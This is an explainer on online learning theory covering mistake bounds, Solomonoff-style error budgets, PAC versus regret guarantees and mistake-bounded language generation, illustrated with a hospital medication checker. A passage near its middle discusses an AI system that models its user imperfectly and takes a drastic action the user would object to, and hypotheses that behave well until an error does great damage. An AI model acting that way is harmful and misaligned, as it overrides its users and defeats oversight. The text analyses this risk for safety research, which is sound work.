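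For a checker that only approves or holds orders, "right" or "wrong" is as good as full feedback because it reveals the correct decision. The problem is harder when the checker gets feedback only on orders it approves. Researchers call this apple tasting, because the only way to tell whether an apple is good is to bite into it. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 drug combinations is safe. With full feedback, the checker can hold everything until it wrongly holds the safe combination, which is its only error. With feedback only on approvals, it gets no signal that this hold was wrong, so it may repeat the error every time the combination appears. To avoid this, it has to approve some doubtful orders, most of which are unsafe. A lower bound by Helmbold and colleagues, restated in *Apple Tasting* (2023), implies at least 250 expected errors over a million orders, even though one rule is always right.

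Li and colleagues study a learner with still less information. It sees valid examples, such as grammatical sentences, and must produce new ones without ever finding out whether they are valid. For a class with Littlestone dimension d, it can keep its errors to the order of d log(1 + T/d) when a correct hypothesis exists. For some classes this is the best possible bound, so the total grows indefinitely even though a learner with full feedback would make at most d errors.

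### Limits that do not depend on the number of rounds

The formula √((T/2) ln N) grows over time, even if the best rule has stopped making errors. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, avoid this by replacing T with m, the number of errors the best rule makes. They prove that a randomized learner's optimal regret is on the order of √(md) + d, where d is again the Littlestone dimension. If the best rule makes only a few errors in total, so does the learner, however long it runs. The result also covers infinite classes if d is finite. A deterministic learner's optimal total is about 2m errors, plus terms of the same order.

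Geneson and colleagues add a limit with a simple proof. It applies to any learner that makes at most d errors when some rule is always right. If the learner makes d + 1 errors, the best rule must have erred at least once since the last restart, so the learner discards what it has learned and starts again. If the best rule makes m errors in total, the learner makes at most (d + 1)(m + 1) − 1. For the ten-sign checker, this limit is 21 errors if the best rule errs once, compared with 26 for weighted majority. Weighted majority has the lower limit if the best rule errs two or more times.

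They also show that when there are k possible answers, no rule is perfect, and the learner hears only "right" or "wrong", the worst-case number of errors is (k ln k)d + km, up to a constant factor. With full feedback, they prove an upper bound on the order of d + m ln k, but leave open whether it is the best possible. So when a checker chooses among ten dose levels, each error by the best rule may add about ten errors with right-or-wrong feedback, and at most about ln 10 ≈ 2.3 with full feedback, ignoring constant factors.

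Achieving the best regret can require an impractical amount of computation. A standard method runs many copies of a learner designed for the realizable case, each with a different set of rounds in which its answer is reversed. For one copy, these are exactly the rounds in which the learner would otherwise disagree with the best rule, so that copy reproduces all the best rule's answers. Randomized weighted voting among the copies keeps the regret against that copy low, but the method needs on the order of T^d copies.

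Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2026), in *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning*, reduce this by discarding a copy as soon as no rule in the class could have produced its answers. Checking this takes on the order of T^(v+1) queries over T rounds, where v is the VC dimension of the class. For dose thresholds, v is 1, so a million rounds would take about a trillion queries. They also show that if a learner can access the class only through queries, and makes Q of them with Q far below √T, its regret can be on the order of T/Q. With 100 queries in a million rounds, that is about 10,000 errors.

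All these limits require a finite Littlestone dimension, or at least a class that is not too large, and neural networks can meet neither condition. Geneson and colleagues show that a network with n inputs and a single layer of standard units can be learned with n + 1 errors. With two layers, one input and four hidden units, there is no limit on the number of errors. Such a network can imitate a threshold at any point, so an adversary can keep halving the interval as it did with the doses.

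Actual networks store their weights with finite precision, so the class is finite but enormous. A billion weights of 16 bits each allow up to 2^(16 billion) different networks. For a class this large, the regret bound exceeds the number of rounds T, and is therefore uninformative, until T reaches about 5.5 billion. A trained network may do far better, but a bound that treats all possible weight settings as equally likely cannot show that it will.

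## How the prior sets the error budget

The bound for large networks treated all hypotheses as equally likely, but a learner can also give them different prior weights. Its error budget, the total number of errors or total loss that the guarantee allows, then depends on the prior weight of the right hypothesis instead of the size of the class.

### The central inequality

A Bayes mixture is a predictor that averages all hypotheses by their current weights. Suppose that each hypothesis ν gives a probability ν(x) to every possible sequence x of findings, and starts with a prior weight w_ν. The weights add up to one. The mixture gives the sequence the probability

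ξ(x) = Σ w_ν ν(x).

One term of this sum belongs to the true hypothesis μ, and no other term is negative. Writing w for the prior weight of μ, it follows that for every sequence

ξ(x) ≥ w μ(x).

*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) calls this the most important property of the mixture. The property leads to a limit on the log loss. For a single prediction, the log loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the predictor gave to what then happened. The loss is 0 if p was 100%, 0.69 if p was 50%, and 4.6 if p was 1%.

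Multiplying the probabilities from all the rounds gives the probability of the whole sequence. The cumulative log loss is therefore minus the logarithm of that probability, an identity that, as *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) explains, holds for every sequence and every way of predicting it. Taking logarithms in the inequality above gives

−ln ξ(x) ≤ −ln μ(x) + ln(1/w).

The mixture's total loss is therefore at most ln(1/w) more than the true hypothesis's, however many rounds there are. The derivation doesn't assume that μ is true, so the same bound holds against every hypothesis in the mixture, with that hypothesis's weight in place of w.

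### From log loss to errors

If the truth is a rule that is always right, it gives the actual findings a probability of 1 and has no loss. The mixture's entire loss is then at most ln(1/w). Suppose the checker always gives the answer that the mixture considers more likely. Whenever it errs, the mixture gave the right answer a probability of at most 50%, so each error costs at least ln 2. Hence

number of errors ≤ ln(1/w) / ln 2 = log₂(1/w).

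With base-2 logarithms the loss comes out in bits, and each error costs at least one bit. For 1,024 equally likely rules the budget is ten bits, which matches the limit for halving. The six medication orders in the earlier example use up the budget as follows:

| Round | Probability given to the right answer | Loss in bits | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 2 | errs |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | is right |
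| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | errs |
| 4 | 3/4 | 0.42 | is right |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1.58 | errs |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | is right |

The losses add up to exactly five bits, because the 32 surviving rules held 1/32 of the original weight. The checker made only three errors, because two of them each produced a loss of more than one bit, and round 4 added to the total even though the checker was right. In that round, a quarter of the weight was on the wrong answer.

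### Solomonoff's prior

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a mixture over every probability distribution that a computer program can compute. Each hypothesis has a prior weight of 2^(−K), where K is its description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies it. The programs must be self-delimiting, meaning that no complete program is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to no more than one.

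Substituting 2^(−K) for w gives log₂(1/w) = K. If a K-bit program generates a sequence of yes-or-no answers, Solomonoff's mixture makes at most about K errors in predicting it. Chernov and colleagues note that one cannot expect a better bound in general, since each round can reveal at most one bit about the program. The bound does not specify when the last error will occur.

Rathmanner and Hutter describe another way to arrive at the same predictor in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011). If a computer runs a program whose bits are chosen by coin tosses, each n-bit program comes up with probability 2^(−n). The probability that the output begins with a given sequence then equals, up to a constant factor, the probability the mixture gives to that sequence. Short programs dominate this probability even though nobody deliberately favoured them, and Rathmanner and Hutter regard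 this as a fundamental justification for preferring simple explanations.

### When the truth is partly random

If the process is partly random, even a predictor that knows the true probabilities will make errors. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the mixture's probabilities still approach the true ones. For yes-or-no outcomes, let δ be the gap in a round between the mixture's probability of "yes" and the true probability. The expected excess log loss in that round is at least 2δ², and its total over all rounds is at most ln(1/w), so the expected sum of δ² is at most ½ ln(1/w).

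For a truth with a description length of 100 bits, this sum is at most 34.7. The expected number of rounds in which the mixture is off by more than ten percentage points is therefore at most about 3,470.

This does not yet limit the number of errors. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that the squared gaps could have a finite sum even if the chance of an error in round n shrank only like 1/n, which adds up to infinitely many errors, while a fully informed predictor made only finitely many. He rules this out with a direct bound. Let E be the expected number of errors of a predictor that knows the true probabilities and always picks the likelier outcome. A mixture that picks the outcome it considers likelier makes fewer than

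E + H + √(4EH + H²)

errors in expectation, where H is at most ln(1/w), apart from a constant in Solomonoff's case. If the informed predictor makes 10,000 errors, the mixture makes at most about 1,740 more for a 100-bit truth. The excess can keep growing with the square root of E, so it has a fixed limit only if E does.

Hutter illustrates the bound with a betting game. A dealer throws one of two dice in each round, following a hidden rule. One die has four black faces and two white ones, and the other has the reverse. The player pays $3 per round and gets $5 for naming the right colour. A player who knows which die is in play and always names the more likely colour is wrong in a third of the rounds and earns 33 cents per round on average. A player who knows the same odds but names colours at random in proportion to them is wrong in four ninths of the rounds and loses 22 cents per round on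 average.

A mixture that always names the colour it considers likelier will eventually make money. By Hutter's bound, its expected winnings are positive after about 229 rounds for each bit needed to describe the game, or about 4,600 rounds for a 20-bit description. Learning is slow because the noise gives even the informed player an error rate of 33%, not far below the break-even rate of 40%.

### Dividing the budget among hypotheses

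Under Solomonoff's prior, a rule with a 20-bit description has a budget of about 20 errors, and a rule with a 100-bit description has a budget of about 100. Each additional bit halves the prior weight and adds one error to the budget.

No prior can give every hypothesis a small budget. A hypothesis with a budget of b bits or less has a weight of at least 2^(−b). The weights add up to at most one, so at most 2^b hypotheses can have such a budget. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) calls this scarcity. At most 1,024 hypotheses can have a budget of ten bits or less, and at most about a million can have a budget of 20 bits or less. Lowering the budget further for some hypotheses means taking weight from others.

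Suppose the hospital's pharmacologists think few of the ten warning signs matter for this drug, and give each sign an independent 10% chance of mattering. The table compares the resulting budgets, in bits, with those under equal weights. The last column uses the average of the two priors.

| Signs that matter | Number of such rules | Equal weights | 10% chance per sign | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
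| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 45 | 10 | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 120 | 10 | 11.0 | 10.4 |
| 5 | 252 | 10 | 17.4 | 11.0 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 33.2 | 11.0 |

The pharmacologists' prior allows fewer errors than equal weights do if at most two signs matter. For the other 968 rules it allows more, up to 33 if all ten signs matter. Such a prior therefore gives a better guarantee only to someone with good reason to expect the true rule to be simple.

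Hedging, however, adds at most one bit to the lower of the two budgets, because the half-and-half prior gives every rule at least half the weight it has under either of the other two priors. Here the extra bit does not raise the overall limit on errors. Every budget in the last column is below 11 bits (the last two round to 11.0), and errors come in whole numbers, so the checker can never make more than ten.

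### The choice of programming language

The length of a description depends on its language. A rule that takes 20 bits in one language may take thousands in another. The difference has a limit, because an interpreter written in language A can run any program written in language B. If the interpreter takes 10,000 bits, no hypothesis needs more than 10,000 extra bits in A compared with B.

This constant can be decisive for a safety guarantee, since it can raise the budget from 20 errors to 10,020. Theorists usually ignore it because it does not grow with the amount of data. Anybody who already knew the right rule could also design a language in which describing that rule takes a single bit. The number of errors allowed is therefore meaningful only if the designers choose the language before they know the right rule, and for reasons they can defend.

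Rathmanner and Hutter accept that nobody has agreed on a natural choice of language. They note that for any short sequence and any continuation of it, some language makes the mixture predict that continuation. They propose reducing the problem by supplying background knowledge, either as earlier observations or as additional input to the programs. A hospital, for example, could supply a pharmacology textbook. The right rule for a drug may be very short as a program that can use the textbook, and if the book is useless, ignoring it adds almost nothing to a program's length.

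### Following only the best hypothesis

A full mixture has to evaluate every hypothesis in every round. Following only the hypothesis with the highest current weight takes less computation, but the error budget can be exponentially larger. Each error by the mixture eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, because at least that much was on the wrong answer, while an error by a single hypothesis may eliminate only that hypothesis.

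The ten-sign checker shows how many errors this can cause. Suppose all ten signs matter, and the checker's prior is nearly equal across rules but very slightly favours those with fewer signs. The checker follows the simplest surviving rule, which at first is that no sign matters. An adversary sends an order that shows exactly the signs this rule ignores, and the checker wrongly approves it. The error removes only the rule the checker followed, because every other surviving rule includes at least one of those signs. The adversary can repeat this until only the right rule is left, after 1,023 errors. A checker that used the full mixture would make at most one error on the same orders, since all but one of the surviving rules would hold each order.

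For a deterministic truth of prior weight w, following the best hypothesis leads to fewer than 1/w errors, because at most 1/w hypotheses can have as much weight as the truth. Poland and Hutter prove a similar limit for random processes in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*. The sum of squared gaps between predicted and true probabilities is at most on the order of 1/w, and they give an example that reaches this order. The corresponding limit for the mixture is ln(1/w). For a 20-bit truth, the limit is 20 errors for the mixture and about a million for the best hypothesis. For a 100-bit truth, the limits are 100 and about 10³⁰.

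Poland and Hutter also observe that much of machine learning resembles the method that needs less computation. Developers who train a neural network with a penalty for complexity, and then use only that network, are approximately searching for the best single hypothesis. Christiano makes the same comparison in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post on learning to imitate a human demonstrator. He expects efficient algorithms in general to run one hypothesis most of the time.

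Michael Cohen, who wrote the post, replies that the worst case is implausible because it requires the leading hypotheses to err one at a time, each in a different round. He expects that at least half of the hypotheses with more weight than the truth would fail to predict an ordinary observation, such as a particular paragraph of text. Each such observation would eliminate the hypotheses that failed, keeping the number of errors close to logarithmic. Christiano answers that this rapid elimination must end if some hypotheses predict correctly until a moment when an error does great damage. Cohen's argument is about typical hypotheses, and nobody has turned it into a theorem, so the guarantee for a single hypothesis remains the exponential one.

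In special cases a full mixture can be computed efficiently. Rathmanner and Hutter describe context tree weighting, a compression method that predicts the next symbol from the few before it. It averages over all prediction trees up to a chosen depth, giving simpler trees more weight. The number of trees grows doubly exponentially with the depth, but a single data structure that is fast to update computes the average exactly.

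### What is left after training

The budget covers all the errors the learner ever makes, including those in training, but a hospital cares about how much of it remains when the checker goes into use. For a finite class, the central inequality also holds from any later round onwards, with the current weights in place of the prior weights. If the right rule has weight w′ at that point, the remaining budget is log₂(1/w′).

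For example, the training year without any pregnant patients might leave only two rules, which would reduce the budget from ten errors to one.

Chernov and colleagues prove a similar result for Solomonoff's mixture. After the learner has seen data x of length l, the expected excess log loss over all future rounds is, in bits, at most

K(μ|x) + K(l) + a constant.

Here K(μ|x) is the length of the shortest program that specifies the truth when it can read the data, and K(l) is the description length of the number l, which is at most about 2 log₂ l. The first term is close to zero if the data already contain everything about the truth, but it stays close to the original budget if the future is quite unlike the past, because the data then help little.

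The main example is a sequence that repeats one image forever. A typical random image of 512 by 512 pixels with 24-bit colour takes 3 · 2²¹ bits (about 6.3 million) to describe. Solomonoff's original bound therefore allows about 6.3 million errors, although any sensible learner would expect the same image again after seeing it a few times. Under the new bound, the error budget remaining after one round is a small constant, because a program that can read the first image needs only a few instructions to repeat it. The original bound is loose here because it allows for only one bit of learning per round, while the first image provides millions of bits.

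The term K(l) covers the possibility that the process changes after l rounds. Suppose a source produces l 0s and then only 1s. Just before the first 1, the learner has seen only 0s, and the mixture gives the change a probability of roughly 2^(−K(l)). The loss in that round is therefore about K(l) bits. For most dates near the millionth round, K(l) is at least about 20 bits, so the learner makes one error while being more than 99.999% confident. The hospital's revised guidelines are a change of this kind. A class that includes dated changes can cover them, but it needs additional bits to specify the date and the new rule.

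If the truth is deterministic, the remaining budget can only shrink, because the right rule never loses weight. The budget can grow if the truth is a random process, since unlucky data may favour a wrong hypothesis. Chernov and colleagues show that the future loss can exceed the original bound after untypical data, but such data are rare. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen notes that the inverse of the truth's current weight never rises in expectation. The chance that the remaining budget ever exceeds the original by c bits or more is therefore at most 2^(−c), which is less than one in a thousand for ten bits.

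### Whether the truth is in the class

If the true hypothesis has prior weight w = 0, ln(1/w) is infinite and the bound doesn't limit the errors. This may seem a minor concern for Solomonoff's mixture because its class of hypotheses is so large. Rathmanner and Hutter extend the guarantee even to some truths that no program can compute, such as a coin whose bias is an uncomputable number. If some computable predictor does well on such a process, the mixture's additional loss is at most about the length of that predictor's description.

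No computer can run Solomonoff's mixture, however, because description lengths are uncomputable. Actual learners use much smaller classes of hypotheses. The central inequality still limits their loss relative to the best hypothesis in their class, but that hypothesis may keep making errors forever, and those errors may be the ones that matter most.

The risk is greatest for systems of intermediate ability. An AI system may have to learn what its user wants when the user's beliefs and wishes are too complex for any of its hypotheses. Simplified hypotheses may still predict the user well enough to make the system very effective, and fail only on the unusual question of whether the user would object to a certain drastic action. The system could then be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe but unable to recognise that the user would want to prevent it. A guarantee that assumes realizability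 does not apply in this case. A more capable system might be safer because it could model the user fully.

*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* argues that realizability is a reasonable assumption for imitation. A learner that has to model the whole world must also model itself, because the world contains it, whereas a learner that has to model only a human demonstrator can be larger than the demonstrator. This makes realizability possible in principle, though the size required makes the error budget enormous.

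A short hypothesis may also be impossible to find in practice. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that expands a secret key of perhaps 256 bits into a long sequence that looks random. Solomonoff's mixture, which nobody can compute, would make no more errors on this sequence than there are bits in the program and the key, apart from a constant. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proves that, if secure generators exist, the sequence has nearly as much entropy as true coin tosses for any observer limited to a feasible (polynomial) amount of computation. A practical learner could thus hardly do better than guess for as long as the sequence continues, even though the true hypothesis is short.

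### Budgets for very large models

In the same discussion, Christiano estimates that the prior weight of a correct model of a human demonstrator is probably below 2^(−10¹⁴). Taking the logarithm still leaves a budget of a hundred trillion errors. A system that made a billion decisions a day could get every one wrong for about 270 years without exceeding it. If the true hypothesis took only a trillion bits to specify, the size Christiano suggests for a future model, the budget would still allow nearly three years of constant error at that rate.

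These figures are for a learner that has not yet seen any data. Training on a large body of text may use up most of the budget before release, since a single word can use up several bits. The remaining budget would depend on how much the training data leave undetermined, which nobody can calculate for a real model.

The number of stored bits also overstates how complex a network is. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) notes that counting every weight at full precision seems to contradict the preference for short descriptions, but that trained networks can often be compressed greatly. It proves that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have measures of description length with guarantees like those of Kolmogorov complexity. A prior based on such a measure could give a well-behaved large network a far higher probability than a uniform prior would.

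Researchers have begun to use cumulative log loss to estimate how much information trained networks contain. Imagine a sender and a receiver who have identical untrained networks and the same pictures, but only the sender knows the labels. The sender transmits the labels in batches, using the network's current predictions to shorten the message, and after each batch both train their networks on the labels sent so far. At the end, the receiver has the labels and the trained network. The length of the whole message is the cumulative log loss. Subtracting the final network's loss on the same labels gives an estimate of how many bits went into the network.

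This estimate is the area between the training loss curve and its final level, as *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) explains. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* uses the same area to estimate the learnable structure in data. It also uses a stricter method, which usually gives lower figures but ranks datasets similarly. The paper describes the structure in a typical dataset as orders of magnitude smaller than the random content. If so, most of a model's total loss comes from detail that even the best feasible predictor would get wrong, and only a small part is the extra loss while the model is still learning.

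In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove that under certain conditions the expected value of this estimate is at least the description length of the trained network, measured by how probable the training procedure makes that network. They trained 540 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. The estimate had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between a network's error rates on new and training pictures, compared with 0.08 for an earlier measure of the information in the weights. Results were similar for 99 networks on the 100-category version, except for three badly undertrained networks with negative estimates, to which the theorem does not apply.

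This is good evidence that networks which absorb fewer bits generalize better to pictures of the same kind, but it does not provide an error budget. The central inequality uses the prior weight of the truth to limit all future loss. Yang and colleagues instead use past loss to limit the description length of the network that training found. That network may be simple and still wrong about a kind of picture missing from the data. Yang and colleagues cannot check their main condition directly for deep networks, and they leave language models to future work.

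A trained network can also lack the mixture's guarantee on a problem where the mixture has it. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) compares the two on sequences from a small class of programs. A mixture that weights the programs by description length has a bounded excess loss. A neural network trained on samples from the same class fell 112.4 bits behind a standard method that ignores description length, and was still falling another 5.1 bits behind per step. At that rate, it would eventually exceed any fixed error budget.

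## Convergence-time guarantees: a promise about when errors stop

Suppose the hospital's pharmacists want to stop reviewing the checker's decisions. An error budget cannot tell them when this is safe, because the last allowed error may come next week or in thirty years. They need a promise about time, and learning theory offers four:

- Eventual correctness: the learner makes a last error at some point, but nobody can say when.
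- Known time of last mistake: the learner never errs again after a number of rounds, or of distinct inputs, that somebody can state in advance.
- PAC sample size: after a stated number of random examples, the learner's error rate is probably below a stated level.
- Limit on bad rounds: the number of rounds in which the learner falls short of the best possible result by more than a stated threshold probably never exceeds a stated limit.

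Any mistake bound implies that errors eventually stop, since a finite number of errors must include a last one. But it doesn't limit when that last error occurs, because the first pregnant patient may arrive after any number of orders. Counting only distinct orders does give a limit, but one too high to be useful. Ten signs can appear in 1,024 combinations, and the last error can come on the last combination. If the other nine signs all matter, the checker should hold every order that shows pregnancy together with another sign, whether or not pregnancy matters. Only an order with pregnancy as its sole sign can then reveal whether pregnancy matters.

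The hospital can at least tell when the errors have ended, because the checker cannot err again once only one rule is left on the list. An infinite list may never shrink to one rule, because some other remaining rule may always differ from the true one in a case that nobody has seen.

### Rare errors after a known number of examples

PAC learning bounds the number of orders needed before errors become rare, but it makes the much stronger assumption that orders are independent draws from one fixed distribution. A rule that decides more than 1% of such orders wrongly has a chance below 0.99^m of agreeing with the pharmacist on m orders in a row. At most 1,023 rules can be this bad, so the chance that any of them survives is below 1,023 × 0.99^m, which falls under 1% once m reaches 1,148. After 1,148 orders, the hospital can be 99% confident that every surviving rule errs on at most 1% of orders.

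This guarantee limits the error rate, but errors may continue indefinitely. If the hospital permanently adopts one surviving rule at that point and processes 100,000 orders a year, the guarantee allows about 1,000 errors every year.

### Why PAC and regret bounds do not imply each other

In reinforcement learning, "PAC" usually refers to a limit on the number of bad rounds. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) studies learners that act in episodes of fixed length, such as courses of treatment for successive patients. For each patient, the gap is the expected result of the best policy minus that of the learner's policy. Regret is the sum of the gaps. Under a PAC guarantee with threshold ε and failure probability δ, the number of patients with a gap above ε never exceeds a stated limit, with probability at least 1 − δ.

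Suppose a learner chooses treatments, and each patient's chance of a cure is four percentage points lower than under the best policy. The learner satisfies a PAC guarantee with a five-point threshold because none of these shortfalls counts as an error, but over a million patients it cures about 40,000 fewer people than the best policy would. Many PAC algorithms behave like this because they stop learning once they find a policy within the threshold.

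Regret has the opposite weakness. A learner that gave the worst treatment to patients 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the best treatment to everyone else, would mistreat only 1,000 of the first million patients. Its regret over T patients would grow no faster than √T, which is usually the best possible order, but the learner would never stop mistreating patients. As Dann and colleagues point out, regret also doesn't distinguish a few severe complications from many minor side effects.

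In some problems, no learner can satisfy both guarantees. Suppose treatment A cures 60% of patients and treatment B cures either 50% or 70%, but the learner doesn't know which. If B cures 50%, a PAC guarantee with a five-point threshold means that the learner probably gives B only a limited number of times. But if B cures 70%, bad luck in those few trials could make it look worse than A, and the learner would then abandon B and lose ten percentage points on every later patient. This happens with a fixed positive probability, so the expected regret grows in proportion to the number of patients. The learner can avoid this only by continuing to try B indefinitely, and if B cures 50%, each of those trials is an error above the threshold.

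A PAC guarantee gives a loose bound on regret if the number of patients T is fixed in advance. If at most 1/ε² patients have a gap above ε, they lose at most 1/ε² cures in total, and the others lose at most ε each. Setting ε = T^(−1/3) balances the two losses and gives a regret bound on the order of T^(2/3). Ignoring constant factors, that is about 10,000 lost cures for a million patients, compared with about 1,000 for a bound of √T.

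Dann and colleagues propose a stronger guarantee, uniform-PAC, which limits the number of episodes that fall short of the best by more than ε, for every threshold ε at once and with a single failure probability. If the limit is 10/ε², for example, at most 1,000 patients ever lose more than ten points, and at most 100,000 lose more than one point. A learner that stayed four points below the best forever would exceed the limit for a three-point threshold, and one that kept returning to the worst treatment would exceed the limits for larger thresholds too. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the learner and the best therefore shrinks to zero. An optimal uniform-PAC bound also gives regret on the order of √T, apart from logarithmic factors.

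Earlier algorithms did not meet this standard. Those with good regret typically choose the treatment whose average result so far, plus a margin for uncertainty, is highest. The margin is about √(log T / n), where T is the total number of patients and n is the number of times the learner has tried the treatment. It slowly widens as T grows, so the algorithm eventually tries every treatment again. Dann and colleagues' algorithm, UBEV, uses a margin of about √(log log n / n), which does not depend on T. For small ε, UBEV has at most on the order of SAH⁴/ε² bad episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode.

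This is consistent with the example of the two treatments, which concerned expected regret. Uniform-PAC keeps regret low with probability 1 − δ, and in the remaining cases the learner may permanently abandon the better treatment. If a hospital sets δ to 1%, it accepts a 1% chance of that. The guarantee also does not limit when the bad episodes can happen.

### One mistake, arbitrarily late

Work on language generation directly compares the number of errors with the time of the last error. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's 2024 model, a language is any infinite set of valid items, and the target is one language from a known list. In each round, a generator outputs an item that it has not yet been shown, and an adversary then shows it a new item from the target. For example, a program might draft treatment plans for a department whose standards it has not been given. After each draft, a consultant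 shows it another acceptable plan, without commenting on the draft.

Existing results guarantee that the generator's mistakes eventually stop, but they differ in what the deadline can depend on. *GenLimitLib* (Li and Zhang, 2026) makes these differences explicit in definitions written in Lean, a proof-checking language. In "generation in the limit", the deadline may depend on the target and the order of the examples. In "non-uniform" generation it may depend only on the target, and in "uniform" generation it is the same for every target and order. An operator who does not know the target can therefore state a deadline in advance only for uniform generation. Deadlines count distinct examples, so an adversary cannot delay learning by repeating examples.

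*Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) gives an example with two languages that have exactly n items in common. The adversary shows the common items first. While some remain unseen, the generator can output one of them and be right whichever language is the target. After n rounds none are left, so the generator must output an item that belongs to only one of the languages, and the adversary chooses the other as the target. The next example reveals the target, so the generator makes no more mistakes. If n is a million, its only mistake comes in round 1,000,001.

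### Doubling the weights

Kleinberg and colleagues then give an algorithm that limits the number of mistakes for any finite list of N languages. It adapts a method that Joshi and colleagues developed for learning from correct demonstrations. Every language starts with a weight of 1. In each round, the generator outputs the unseen item for which the languages containing it have the highest total weight. The adversary shows its example, and the generator updates every weight:

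- If the language does not contain the example, its weight becomes zero.
- If it contains the example but not the generator's output, its weight doubles.
- If it contains both, its weight stays the same.

An output is a mistake if the target language does not contain it. The generator does not know which language is the target, so it doubles the weight of every surviving language that does not contain the output.

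The proof shows that the total weight never rises. The generator could have output the adversary's example, but chose an item with at least as much weight. Languages that contain both items count equally toward each, so those containing only the output must weigh at least as much as those containing only the example. The update removes all the weight of the first group and doubles the weight of the second. It therefore removes at least as much as it adds, and the total stays at or below N. Each mistake doubles the target's weight, which reaches 2^M after M mistakes. Since this cannot exceed the total, M ≤ log₂ N.

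For example, suppose four languages form two pairs, and each pair shares one item. The generator outputs the item shared by the first pair, which has weight 2. The adversary shows the item shared by the second pair, which eliminates the first pair and raises the weight of each remaining language to 2. The generator then outputs an item from one of these languages, and the adversary chooses the other language, whose weight rises to 4. The generator has made log₂ 4 = 2 mistakes. Kleinberg and colleagues extend this construction to a tree like Littlestone's, which shows that no limit based only on the size of the list can be better.

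### Finite lists: few mistakes and an early deadline

The earliest possible deadline for a finite list depends on its closure dimension, the size of the largest finite set that is the intersection of some of the languages. Once the generator has seen more examples than this, the intersection of all the surviving languages is larger than any such finite set, so it must be infinite. It therefore contains an unseen item, which is valid whichever surviving language is the target. In the two-language example, the closure dimension is n.

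The doubling algorithm also meets this deadline. An unseen item that belongs to every surviving language has the highest possible weight, so the algorithm outputs such an item whenever one exists. With 1,024 languages and a closure dimension of a million, the algorithm makes at most ten mistakes, and none after seeing more than a million distinct examples. For finite lists of languages, minimising the number of mistakes does not delay the last one.

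A generator can have such a deadline because it chooses what to output and can output only items that all the surviving languages agree on. The medication checker, however, has to answer every order it receives. If two rules differ on only one of infinitely many orders, no number of distinct examples guarantees that the checker has seen that order. The generator's disadvantage is that nobody can tell how many of its ten allowed mistakes it has made, because the consultant never comments on its drafts.

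### Infinite lists: few mistakes or an early deadline

For an infinite list L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, the limits on mistakes depend on the target's position i. Kleinberg and colleagues give Lᵢ a starting weight of 1/i², so that the weights have a finite sum of about 1.64, and let the algorithm consider 2^t languages in round t. The algorithm makes at most log₂ i mistakes before it considers Lᵢ and at most log₂(1.64i²) afterwards. The total number of mistakes is at most 3 log₂ i + 0.72. If the target is in position one million, the algorithm makes at most 60 mistakes.

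Charikar and Pabbaraju's greedy method guarantees an earlier end to mistakes. Kleinberg and colleagues analyse a slightly modified version. In round t, it goes through the languages L₁ to Lₜ in order and keeps each one that fits the examples and shares an unseen item with all those already kept. It then outputs an item that all the kept languages share. If Lᵢ is the target, the last mistake comes by round max(i − 1, m + 1), where m is the size of the largest finite intersection of Lᵢ with languages before it in the list.

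The greedy method can make up to 2(i − 1) mistakes, or nearly two million for a target in position one million. It may err in each of the i − 1 rounds before it considers the target, Lᵢ. After that, each mistake eliminates at least one of the i − 1 earlier languages. The method errs only when no unseen item is in both Lᵢ and all the earlier languages it has kept. The next example is an unseen item of Lᵢ, so at least one of those languages does not contain it and is eliminated.

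Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable. They construct a list of languages for which any generator with a deadline on the order of max(i, m) must make a number of mistakes that grows linearly with i. The languages are built from blocks of items, with n^k items in block k. Each language Lₖ contains blocks 1 to k and infinitely many items that belong to no other language. The adversary shows the blocks in order. After block k, the examples fit Lₖ and every later language, but Lₖ shares no unseen item with any later language.

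The generator now has to choose between an output that is valid for Lₖ and one that is valid for the later languages. If it chooses the later languages, the adversary makes Lₖ the target, and the mistake comes long after the promised deadline. With n = 1,000 and k = 3, the deadline is on the order of a million examples, and the mistake comes after about a billion. If the generator chooses Lₖ, its output is wrong for every later language. To meet the deadline for every early language, it has to choose the current language after each block, so it has made about i − 1 mistakes by the time the adversary reaches Lᵢ.

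Li and Zhang worked out all the best compromises for deterministic generators on lists of this type. Suppose block k has 10^k items. The table compares three strategies for two possible targets, with deadlines measured in distinct examples.

| Bet after block k | Mistakes if L₅ is the target | Deadline for L₅ | Mistakes if L₆ is the target | Deadline for L₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always on Lₖ | 4 | 11,111 | 5 | 111,111 |
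| Always on later languages | 1 | 111,111 | 1 | 1,111,111 |
| On Lₖ only if k is even | 3 | 111,111 | 2 | 11,111 |

Always betting on later languages leads to only one mistake whether the target is L₅ or L₆, but makes each deadline about ten times later than always betting on Lₖ. Betting on Lₖ only for even k helps if the target is L₆ and does worse if it is L₅. Li and Zhang prove that for any deterministic generator, some pattern of bets does at least as well on every target at once.

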